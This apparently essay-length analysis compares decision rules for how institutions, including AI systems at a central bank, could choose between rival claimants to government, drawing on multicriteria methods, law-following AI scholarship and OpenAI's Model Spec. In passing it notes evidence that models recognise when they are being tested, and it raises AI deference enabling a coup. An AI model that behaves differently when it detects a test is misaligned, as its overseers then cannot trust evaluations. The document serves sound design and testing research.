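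But the condition also gives a president who expects to lose a new reason to stop the commission from declaring any result. If no result is declared and the court has not ruled either, nobody passes and the system holds. If the condition is instead that no final ruling has gone against the claimant, A fails it and B wins, so the design is in effect a court-first ranking.

### Weighing with a veto

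The ELECTRE methods, which analysts have used since the 1960s for choices such as where to invest or whom to hire, add a veto to a weighted vote. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, explain that option *a* "outranks" option *b* if it passes two tests. The criteria on which *a* is at least as good as *b* must have enough weight in total, and no single criterion may count too strongly against *a*. If *gⱼ*(*a*) is the performance of *a* on criterion *j*, that criterion vetoes *a* when

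*gⱼ*(*b*) − *gⱼ*(*a*) > *vⱼ*,

where *vⱼ* is a threshold set in advance.

In one example, four criteria have equal weight. One option scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the other scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher average, 8.125 against 8.100. But with a veto threshold of 3, its deficit of 3.1 on the last criterion prevents it from outranking the second, whatever its advantages elsewhere. If neither option outranks the other, they are incomparable under this method, which for a central bank's system means a hold.

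The four signals here have no degrees of strength, so the designer has to specify which objection counts as a veto. Suppose a final court ruling against a claimant is a veto, and a claimant also needs more than half of the total weight. In the invented country, A has 57% of the weight, but the court has ruled against A. B has only the 43% that comes from the court. The system therefore holds, obeying neither claimant, whereas it would obey B under the ranking and A under the score.

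This veto lets the court block a claimant but not install one by itself. The ranking and the score could not represent an annulment like Kenya's in 2017, but with the veto, the system would hold its decision until the new election.

A veto also makes obstruction easy if the court is weak. With the effort figures used earlier, B must capture the court and one other signal to be obeyed, a total effort of 9, but can block A by capturing the court alone, an effort of 5. If capturing the court took an effort of 30, B's easiest way to block A would be to capture all three other signals, an effort of 21. Each additional veto creates another way to block. If the electoral commission also had a veto, the system would hold, obeying neither claimant, whenever the court and the commission disagreed, which would happen in 26% of disputes with these reliabilities.

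Figueira and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The methods work best with more than five criteria, and the weights and thresholds have no "true value" to discover. With three or more claimants, the results can be circular, with A outranking B, B outranking C and C outranking A. They regard some instability as a useful sign that the data do not settle the question. An analyst can tell a client that the result is unsettled, but a payment system would have to hold the payment.

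### A score with a waiting band

A waiting band works like the margin for holding derived earlier, but raises the threshold from 80% to 90%. The system obeys a claimant only if the log-odds score makes that claimant more than 90% likely to be entitled. In the invented country, A's probability is 67%, so the system holds.

A threshold of 0.90 requires odds of more than 9 to 1. When each of the four signals favors one claimant or another, the design reduces to obeying the claimant favored by the court and at least two other signals, and otherwise holding. The table compares this design with the others in such disputes.

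| Design | Right | Wrong | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-first ranking | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Log-odds score | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0% |
| Score with a court veto | 88.2% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Score with a 0.90 band | 72.9% | 1.9% | 25.2% |

The band removes more than three quarters of the score's mistakes, but it makes the system hold in a quarter of all disputes, and the score would have been right in three quarters of those. By the earlier reasoning, a threshold of 0.90 is correct if holding does a tenth as much harm as obeying the wrong claimant.

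The band can't reflect a ruling before a court issues it. In the 50-day dispute described earlier, A's probability was already 0.92 on day 10, so the system would have let A move the reserves abroad before the supreme court ruled for B. The design therefore needs a separate rule against irreversible acts while a case is pending.

### Who gains from a hold

Holding favors the claimant with effective control, who stays in the ministries. In Moldova the police remained loyal to Filip's government and kept the new interior minister out of his offices. Vareikis and Blondin report that during those days the Socialists in the new coalition alleged that people were destroying evidence and sending large sums abroad. The president claimed that $50 million had left the country. These accusations came from one side, but a week would have been enough time to do what they alleged.

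An incumbent can also aim for a hold. Suppose he has only control, and all the other signals favor the challenger. Under the 0.90 band, one more signal is enough to force a hold, and certification is the cheapest, at 4. The odds against him are then 4.5 to 1. The plain score and the ranking would both still select the challenger, but the band would produce a hold and leave the incumbent in office.

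A hold therefore has to restrict the claimant in office as much as the rival. The following division is one possibility:

| Continues during a hold | Stops during a hold |
|---|---|
| Pensions and existing public salaries | Moving reserves or other state assets abroad |
| Hospitals, emergency services and air traffic control | Dismissing judges or election officials |
| Payments between banks | Deleting or altering official records |
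| Tax collection and debt payments already due | New long-term contracts and loans |

Salaries are difficult because continuing to pay the police means paying the people who guard one claimant's ministries. If the system stops paying them, families go hungry and the police may start taking money from someone else. The system could keep to the payroll as it stood before the dispute, with no new units, promotions or bonuses. This still helps the incumbent, though less than giving him free use of the budget.

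The threshold can also vary with the order. A threshold of 0.60 may be enough for a temporary appointment, which is easy to reverse, but even 0.95 may be too low for a transfer of all the reserves. Every hold needs a time limit, like the pauses discussed earlier, or the incumbent can just wait.

### Counting the signals and ranking them only to break ties

In *“Take-the-Best” and other simple strategies*, the working paper behind their 2006 article, Hogarth and Karelaia (2003) also tested a hybrid that needs no weights, unlike the veto and the band. It counts the signals on each side equally and uses the ranking only if the count is tied. In the invented country, it picks A by three signals to one.

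They took all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no cues, compared them in all 120 possible pairs, and assumed that a weighted sum gives the right answer for each pair. The percentages therefore measure agreement with the weighted sum, which may be wrong.

| Weights | Ranking | Hybrid | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep: each exceeds the sum of all later ones | 100% | 93% | 81% |
| Fairly even: the second and third outweigh the first, and the third and fourth outweigh the second | 94% | 98% | 87% |

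So the hybrid does better than the ranking when the weights are fairly even, and worse when the top weight dominates. The log-odds weights in the invented country belong in the second row, but that row's percentages overstate the difference between the hybrid and the ranking for these weights. In five of the 120 pairs, the right answer depends on the exact weights, and Hogarth and Karelaia counted every rule as half right on those pairs. With the log-odds weights, the hybrid agrees with the score in 116 pairs, and the ranking agrees with it in 115.

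The hybrid has a larger advantage in disputes where every signal favors somebody. There it gives the same answer as the log-odds score in all 16 patterns, so it is also right 91.8% of the time, but the designer only has to decide that the court breaks ties, without estimating any reliabilities. The two rules differ only when certification or recognition is silent and the court opposes both remaining signals. The score then follows the court, while the hybrid follows the majority.

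The hybrid is also less sensitive to mistakes in the order of cues. If the weights are fairly even and a designer puts the second most important cue first, the ranking's agreement drops from 94% to 88% and the hybrid's from 98% to 94%. Hogarth and Karelaia recommend the hybrid to anyone who is unsure which cue matters most. With steep weights, the ranking remains better as long as the first cue is correct.

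These differences nearly disappear when the evidence is noisy. In simulations with fairly even weights and an order learned from limited data, the ranking was right in 86% of cases and the hybrid in 89%. When the researchers added a moderate amount of random error, the ranking was right in 60% of cases and the hybrid in 61%. The evidence in disputes over government is noisy too, so accuracy alone is a weak reason to prefer either rule.

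Comparing the two rules may be more useful than choosing between them. *Why Do Simple Heuristics Perform Well in Choices with Binary Attributes?*, a later paper on choices among many options, reports that with a similar ranking and hybrid, one is sometimes right when the other is wrong or does not apply. A system could run both rules and hold if they disagree. It would hold in the invented country, and whenever each of the four signals favors a claimant, it would give the same output as the score with a court veto.

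### The cost in predictability

Defenders of a strict ranking can object that every exception makes the output harder to predict. Suppose again that an officer has a 5% chance of getting each relevant fact wrong. In the invented country, 5% of officers would mispredict the output of a plain court-first ranking. If the court must also pass the four entry tests, and does, an officer has to get five facts right, and 23% would mispredict the output. The tests would also give a lawyer for the losing claimant four more points to contest.

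The objection is weaker against the waiting band. In the invented country, 5.7% of officers would fail to predict the hold, compared with 13.5% who would mispredict the score without a band. The difference arises because misreading one of A's three signals no longer changes the output. However, the band makes other disputes harder to predict. If recognition is the only signal that opposes the court, about 14% would get the output wrong, mostly because they would expect a hold.

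Supporters of exceptions can also answer that a strict ranking is predictable only while people are willing to follow it. Poland's government stopped accepting the tribunal's rulings without any published exception. If officials are going to reject some rulings anyway, soldiers and bankers are better off knowing the grounds in advance.

This reply is convincing for tests that a clerk can check against a document, such as a judge's date of appointment or proof that both sides received notice. It fails for a test that simply requires the court to be independent, because each side would apply that test only to rulings it had lost.

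## Whether AI systems can apply either design

An AI system in a central bank would have to check every signal before it could apply either design, possibly within minutes and while both claimants tried to mislead it. A few lines of ordinary software can add four weights or find the first signal on a list. Reading the documents correctly is harder, and so is making a system built to take orders follow the rule instead of the most recent instruction.

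### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents in government should refuse orders to break the law. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". It wants governments to test agents for lawful behavior before using them in sensitive roles, because software doesn't risk prison for obeying an illegal order as a human official does.

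When rivals claim to govern, an order's legality may depend on which of them is the government. If A and B both claim the presidency, an instruction from A's finance minister to move the reserves may be lawful if A is president and theft if B is. An agent that refuses illegal orders therefore still needs a way to choose between the claimants.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should decide what contested law requires. It could reason about the law itself, but it might threaten the legal order by acting on radically unorthodox conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which they find more intuitively appealing because it ties the agent to a human authority. But many rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court. The agent would also have to ignore improper influences on the judges. For example, American federal courts sometimes have to predict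 how a state's highest court would decide a case, and it would be wrong for them to base the prediction on a swing judge being easy to bribe.

A designer might use such predictions before the supreme court has ruled. Suppose they are right 80% of the time and the court has a reliability of 0.90. The predicted ruling then has a reliability of 0.74 and a factor of about 2.8, like the lower-court ruling discussed earlier. Under the score, the certificate's factor of 4 outweighs it. A ranking that treated the prediction as a ruling would let it override the certificate, so a ranking should use only rulings that exist. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) cites mounting evidence that AI is better than people at predicting case outcomes from past decisions, but even 80% may be optimistic here because most supreme courts have decided few disputes between rival presidents,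 if any.

In the United States, a president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether law-following agents would intrude on that power. If two people claimed the presidency, each could issue an interpretation supporting their own claim, so an agent bound by the president's interpretation would first have to know who the president was.

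Boeglin draws on agency law, under which an agent that should realize its instructions could be read in conflicting ways ordinarily has to ask before acting. Asking works when the agent knows whom it acts for, but two rival claimants will each confirm their own orders. Boeglin also argues that an AI system needs less legal skill than a judge because it uses the law only to guide its own conduct, not to settle other people's disputes. That difference is small in a central bank, where a system that sends the reserves to A has settled a large part of the dispute.

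Some scholars would change whom the agent serves. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a suggestion that AI systems could owe duties to the general public or even to "the Constitution". Such an agent would have no personal loyalty to either claimant, but it would still have to decide whose signature made a payment order valid.

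In their survey of this research, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) leave open whether anyone must obey laws made by an illegitimate authority. They are sure that a well-designed AI system would not comply with laws supporting genocide or slavery. In less extreme cases, they see a danger in letting AI systems choose which laws to follow, because this could erode the rule of law.

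An agent could also stay out of the dispute. *Law-Following AI* quotes a suggestion from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* that military AI systems could sit out ambiguous constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. This apparently neutral choice would make the outcome depend on effective control, the signal to which both designs give the least weight.

### Three ways to read an unclear rule

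Any written rule will have to be applied to cases its writers did not foresee. Forethought describes three ways to train an AI system to handle such cases and identifies a danger in each.

Having the system infer what the rule's author meant gives the author too much power, since the author may have had intentions that no other reader could find in the text. For example, an official who drafted the ranking for A's party could later say that "court" had always meant the court A controls.

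The system could instead predict how an appointed committee would interpret the rule. For laws, the natural committee is a court. Forethought warns that such a body could stage a coup if widely used, superhuman AI systems deferred to it fully. Human officials don't defer to courts that completely. The army would probably not support a supreme court that baselessly claimed legislative and executive powers.

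The system could instead judge for itself what the text reasonably means. Someone may then find a loophole, and it is hard to train a system to recognize every loophole as unreasonable.

A court-first ranking has the same problem as the committee. Its defenders can answer that the entry tests described earlier would rule out Forethought's example, because no prior law lets a court appoint itself the government. The tests help less when bribed judges decide an ordinary election case within their powers and after a fair hearing. People might refuse to follow such a ruling, but an AI system would carry it out once it had passed the entry tests.

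The score seems safer because the court can't outweigh the other three signals together. But that protection only works if effective control doesn't depend on the court's ruling, and AI could tie the two together. Suppose all four signals favor A until B captures the court. The bank's score still favors A by 18 to 9. But if AI systems run the army and follow a court-first ranking, the ruling also gives B control of the army. The court and control then outweigh certification and recognition by 13.5 to 12, and the bank's score switches to B, so capturing the court defeats both designs. A designer therefore has to know which rule the other institutions' systems follow before choosing weights for one institution's score.

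Forethought mentions a more promising version of the committee approach, in which the system predicts what the members would say if they were in their right minds and acting in good faith. It concedes that this version is less well defined. If the prediction can replace a real ruling, the AI system is in effect the highest court. It would be safer to have people review any case where the prediction and the ruling differ widely.

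Forethought suggests that orders to autonomous weapons could require several people's approval and that a court could veto unlawful ones. A captured court could then block an order but couldn't give one, much as in the score with a court veto.

Forethought most firmly recommends making an extremely large effort to find edge cases, including absurd ones, before deployment, and testing both the written rules and the models against them. Kenya's annulment and Moldova's 90-day deadline would be good first cases.

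### OpenAI's order of authority

One ranking rule already operates on a large scale. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, describing how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that a model should follow the higher one when two conflict. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should follow a fixed safety rule instead. If a user asks the model to mock him, it should generally do so, because the policy against abuse has a lower authority level than the user.

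UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, which links to the December 18, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, lists the levels of authority as root, system, developer and user. The *Model Spec* (2025) also contains guidelines, which are defaults. Users and developers can override these guidelines but not root or system rules.

This has the structure of a ranking rule, since lower levels apply only where higher levels leave a question open. But it ranks sources of instructions, such as a company and its customers, rather than claimants to govern, and it has no level for a supreme court or an electoral commission. If A's minister and B's minister both write to the central bank's assistant as users, they have the same authority, and a system that followed the most recent message would obey whichever minister wrote last.

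The bank could add a court-first rule at the developer level, above both ministers, but the developer account would then be the weak point. thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, that the order of authority now contained all the other rules, so whoever held the top level could change them. Similarly, a claimant who seized the bank's offices and its developer account could rewrite the court-first rule and so override the supreme court, whatever the published order was.

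Putting the rule at the root level would protect it from both claimants, but then an American company would decide how another country's central bank identifies that country's president.

Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's hierarchy leaves open difficult questions about which rules or values a system should put first. The four signals also leave difficult questions open, mostly about what counts as a ruling.

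### How well models follow ranks and weigh criteria

OpenAI has tested its models against the whole document, including its guidance on personality and tone. The table gives the share of tests in which each model complied.

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

OpenAI also reports that its models have become better at respecting the order of authority. However, the overall rates don't show how often a model obeys the wrong instruction when two conflict, since a reply in the wrong tone also counts as a failure. The rates haven't risen with every new model either. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points below GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI has released newer models since, but even a much higher overall rate would be weak evidence of how a model would perform in a dispute where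 someone is trying to cause a mistake.

There is also some evidence about weighing, from a study described in the workshop proceedings that asked language models and people whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Most scholars think the answer should depend mainly on what the precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. Human jurors give much more weight to how common the precaution is, and the models did the same. Other studies found cases where models and people disagreed, sometimes depending on the model.

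A designer who asks a model to "weigh the evidence" would therefore get weights that nobody chose. They might resemble public opinion, in which case recognition by famous countries could count for more than a certificate from an obscure commission. They might also change when the bank updates its software.

The answers may also vary between runs, so a citizen could lose a case when a neighbor with an identical one won. Boeglin cites Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, which documents inconsistency in AI judging. Kolt and colleagues warn that the randomness in language models could make high-stakes decisions more arbitrary.

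Models' legal knowledge is less of an obstacle. According to the proceedings, GPT-3.5's best grade on law school exams in 2022 was a B, while o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5. But Kolt and colleagues point out that most such tests measure whether a model can do legal work, not whether it obeys the law while doing other tasks.

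These findings support splitting the job between a language model, which reads each document and records which claimant it supports, and ordinary software, which then applies the ranking or the weights. Kolt and colleagues list hybrids of this kind among the ways to build law-abiding systems. The software always gives the same output for the same four codes, so any variation must come from the reading. Splitting the job also removes one of the score's disadvantages, since a computer adds four numbers as reliably as it reads one. The score still requires more documents, though, and the model could misread any of them.

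### Old knowledge, forged documents and identical copies

A model trained on text from 2025 would have learned that Nicolás Maduro was Venezuela's president, but US forces captured him in January 2026. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving AI systems regularly updated legal databases to consult when they act. A system that has to identify a government should likewise take all four signals from dated records, not memory, and hold if it can't reach those records.

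If an AI system relies on outside records, people have a reason to forge them. When all four signals favor A, one forged ruling for B is enough to change the ranking's output, while changing the score's output also takes a second forgery, such as a false certificate. A language model is a poor defense because a good forgery reads like a genuine document. A digital signature is a better one, since the court signs its ruling with a secret key and ordinary software checks the signature. Several judges could each hold part of the key, so that stealing one laptop wouldn't be enough to sign a false ruling. But a signature only proves where a ruling came from, so it doesn't protect against a captured court, which can sign with the genuine key.

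Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 human officials each have an independent 5% chance of misreading a ruling. About 50 will obey the wrong president, and their colleagues will probably notice. If 1,000 copies of one model read the same document and share a flaw, there may instead be a 5% chance that nearly all of them obey the wrong president. The average number of mistakes is about the same, but an error shared by nearly all the copies could give the wrong president control of the country.

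Asking one model several times helps only with random errors. If each reading has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the majority of three readings is wrong about 0.7% of the time. But if a misleading phrase in the document causes the mistake, all three readings will probably be wrong.

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, and that military systems also use models from different AI projects, since suppliers that use the same model share its flaws. Two models with independent 5% error rates would both misread a ruling in 0.25% of disputes but would disagree in 9.5%. If the treasury used one and the central bank the other, each disagreement could leave the two institutions obeying different presidents. It would be better for each institution to run both models and hold off when they disagree.

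### Who sets the rule, and who takes over

The legislature is the most natural body to choose the order or the weights, provided it chooses before anyone knows whom the decision will help. Even an honest AI company would be less suitable. Boeglin notes that some countries are building their own AI systems because they don't believe American ones will reflect their values. They would object more strongly to an American company choosing the rule that identifies their president.

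Publishing the rule lets people check it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* allows anyone to use and adapt the Model Spec, and Forethought argues that people should always have access to the rules of the models they deal with. But a published rule doesn't prove that the running system uses it. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose a right to see the specification and standing instructions that a system actually uses, redacted where needed to protect company secrets. That right should cover the definitions of the four signals as well as their order or weights.

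Some cases should go to people. According to the workshop proceedings, consulting a lawyer about every legal question would make AI agents much less efficient. Human review would reduce efficiency only slightly here because rival governments are rare. The system would need it only when two people claimed the same office and their orders conflicted. The system should also require at least one signal in favor of each claimant, because otherwise anyone could freeze the reserves by claiming to be president.

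Boeglin describes a procedure that O'Keefe proposed for an agent that isn't sure whether an act is legal. The agent gives a human or AI adviser all the relevant information without bias and asks what the legal consequences would be. It then weighs those consequences against the benefit to the person it serves. That last step doesn't work when the question is whom the agent serves, so the reviewers would have to decide themselves.

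Neither claimant should be able to choose or dismiss the people who decide between them. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change how every law-following AI agent in the United States reads the law. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. American law already uses three-judge panels for certain election cases.

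Random selection helps only if most of the judges are independent. The table shows how often captured judges would form a majority.

| Share of judges captured | One judge | Panel of three | Panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 73% |

If most of the judiciary is captured, a larger panel of judges makes things worse. The reviewers could then include people from outside the courts, such as opposition legislators and central bankers with fixed terms, though each group has its own loyalties.

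### An experiment on rival governments

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI systems can apply either design to rival governments. It would not be difficult to run one. The researchers would write court rulings, certificates, diplomatic statements and reports of control for an invented country, covering all 81 patterns of the four signals. Each model would then work under four sets of instructions:

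- apply a court-first ranking;
- apply a score with stated weights;
- weigh the evidence, with no weights given;
- record which claimant each document supports, and leave the rest to ordinary software.

With five wordings of each pattern and ten runs of each wording, this comes to 16,200 answers per model. The researchers could grade answers under the two designs without knowing who was truly entitled to govern, because the rule determines the correct answer. Comparing the fourth condition with the first two would show whether mistakes came from misreading the documents or misapplying the rule.

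An overall accuracy figure could be misleading. With the log-odds weights used earlier, the ranking and the score give the same output in 75 of the 81 patterns. A model that ignored the weights and always followed the court-first ranking would therefore be right in 93% of the patterns when told to use the score. The researchers should write many more disputes for the six patterns in which the designs disagree, and report accuracy on those disputes separately.

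They should also swap the claimants' names and change the order of the documents, since neither should affect the answer. Some disputes should contain traps, such as a forged ruling, an annulment that names no winner or a certificate that the commission has withdrawn. In others, a claimant should send the system urgent orders while it is still reading. Kolt and colleagues recommend repeating tests with different randomness settings and tools, comparing models with people, and having testers try to provoke failures. They also cite evidence that models can recognize when someone is testing them, so the disputes should arrive during ordinary bank work.

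The number of separate disputes matters more than the number of runs. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 independently written disputes, the researchers can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of disputes like those. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 disputes without a mistake. Neither result would be much evidence of how the model would handle a dispute in which a claimant's staff had spent months looking for a document that makes it fail.
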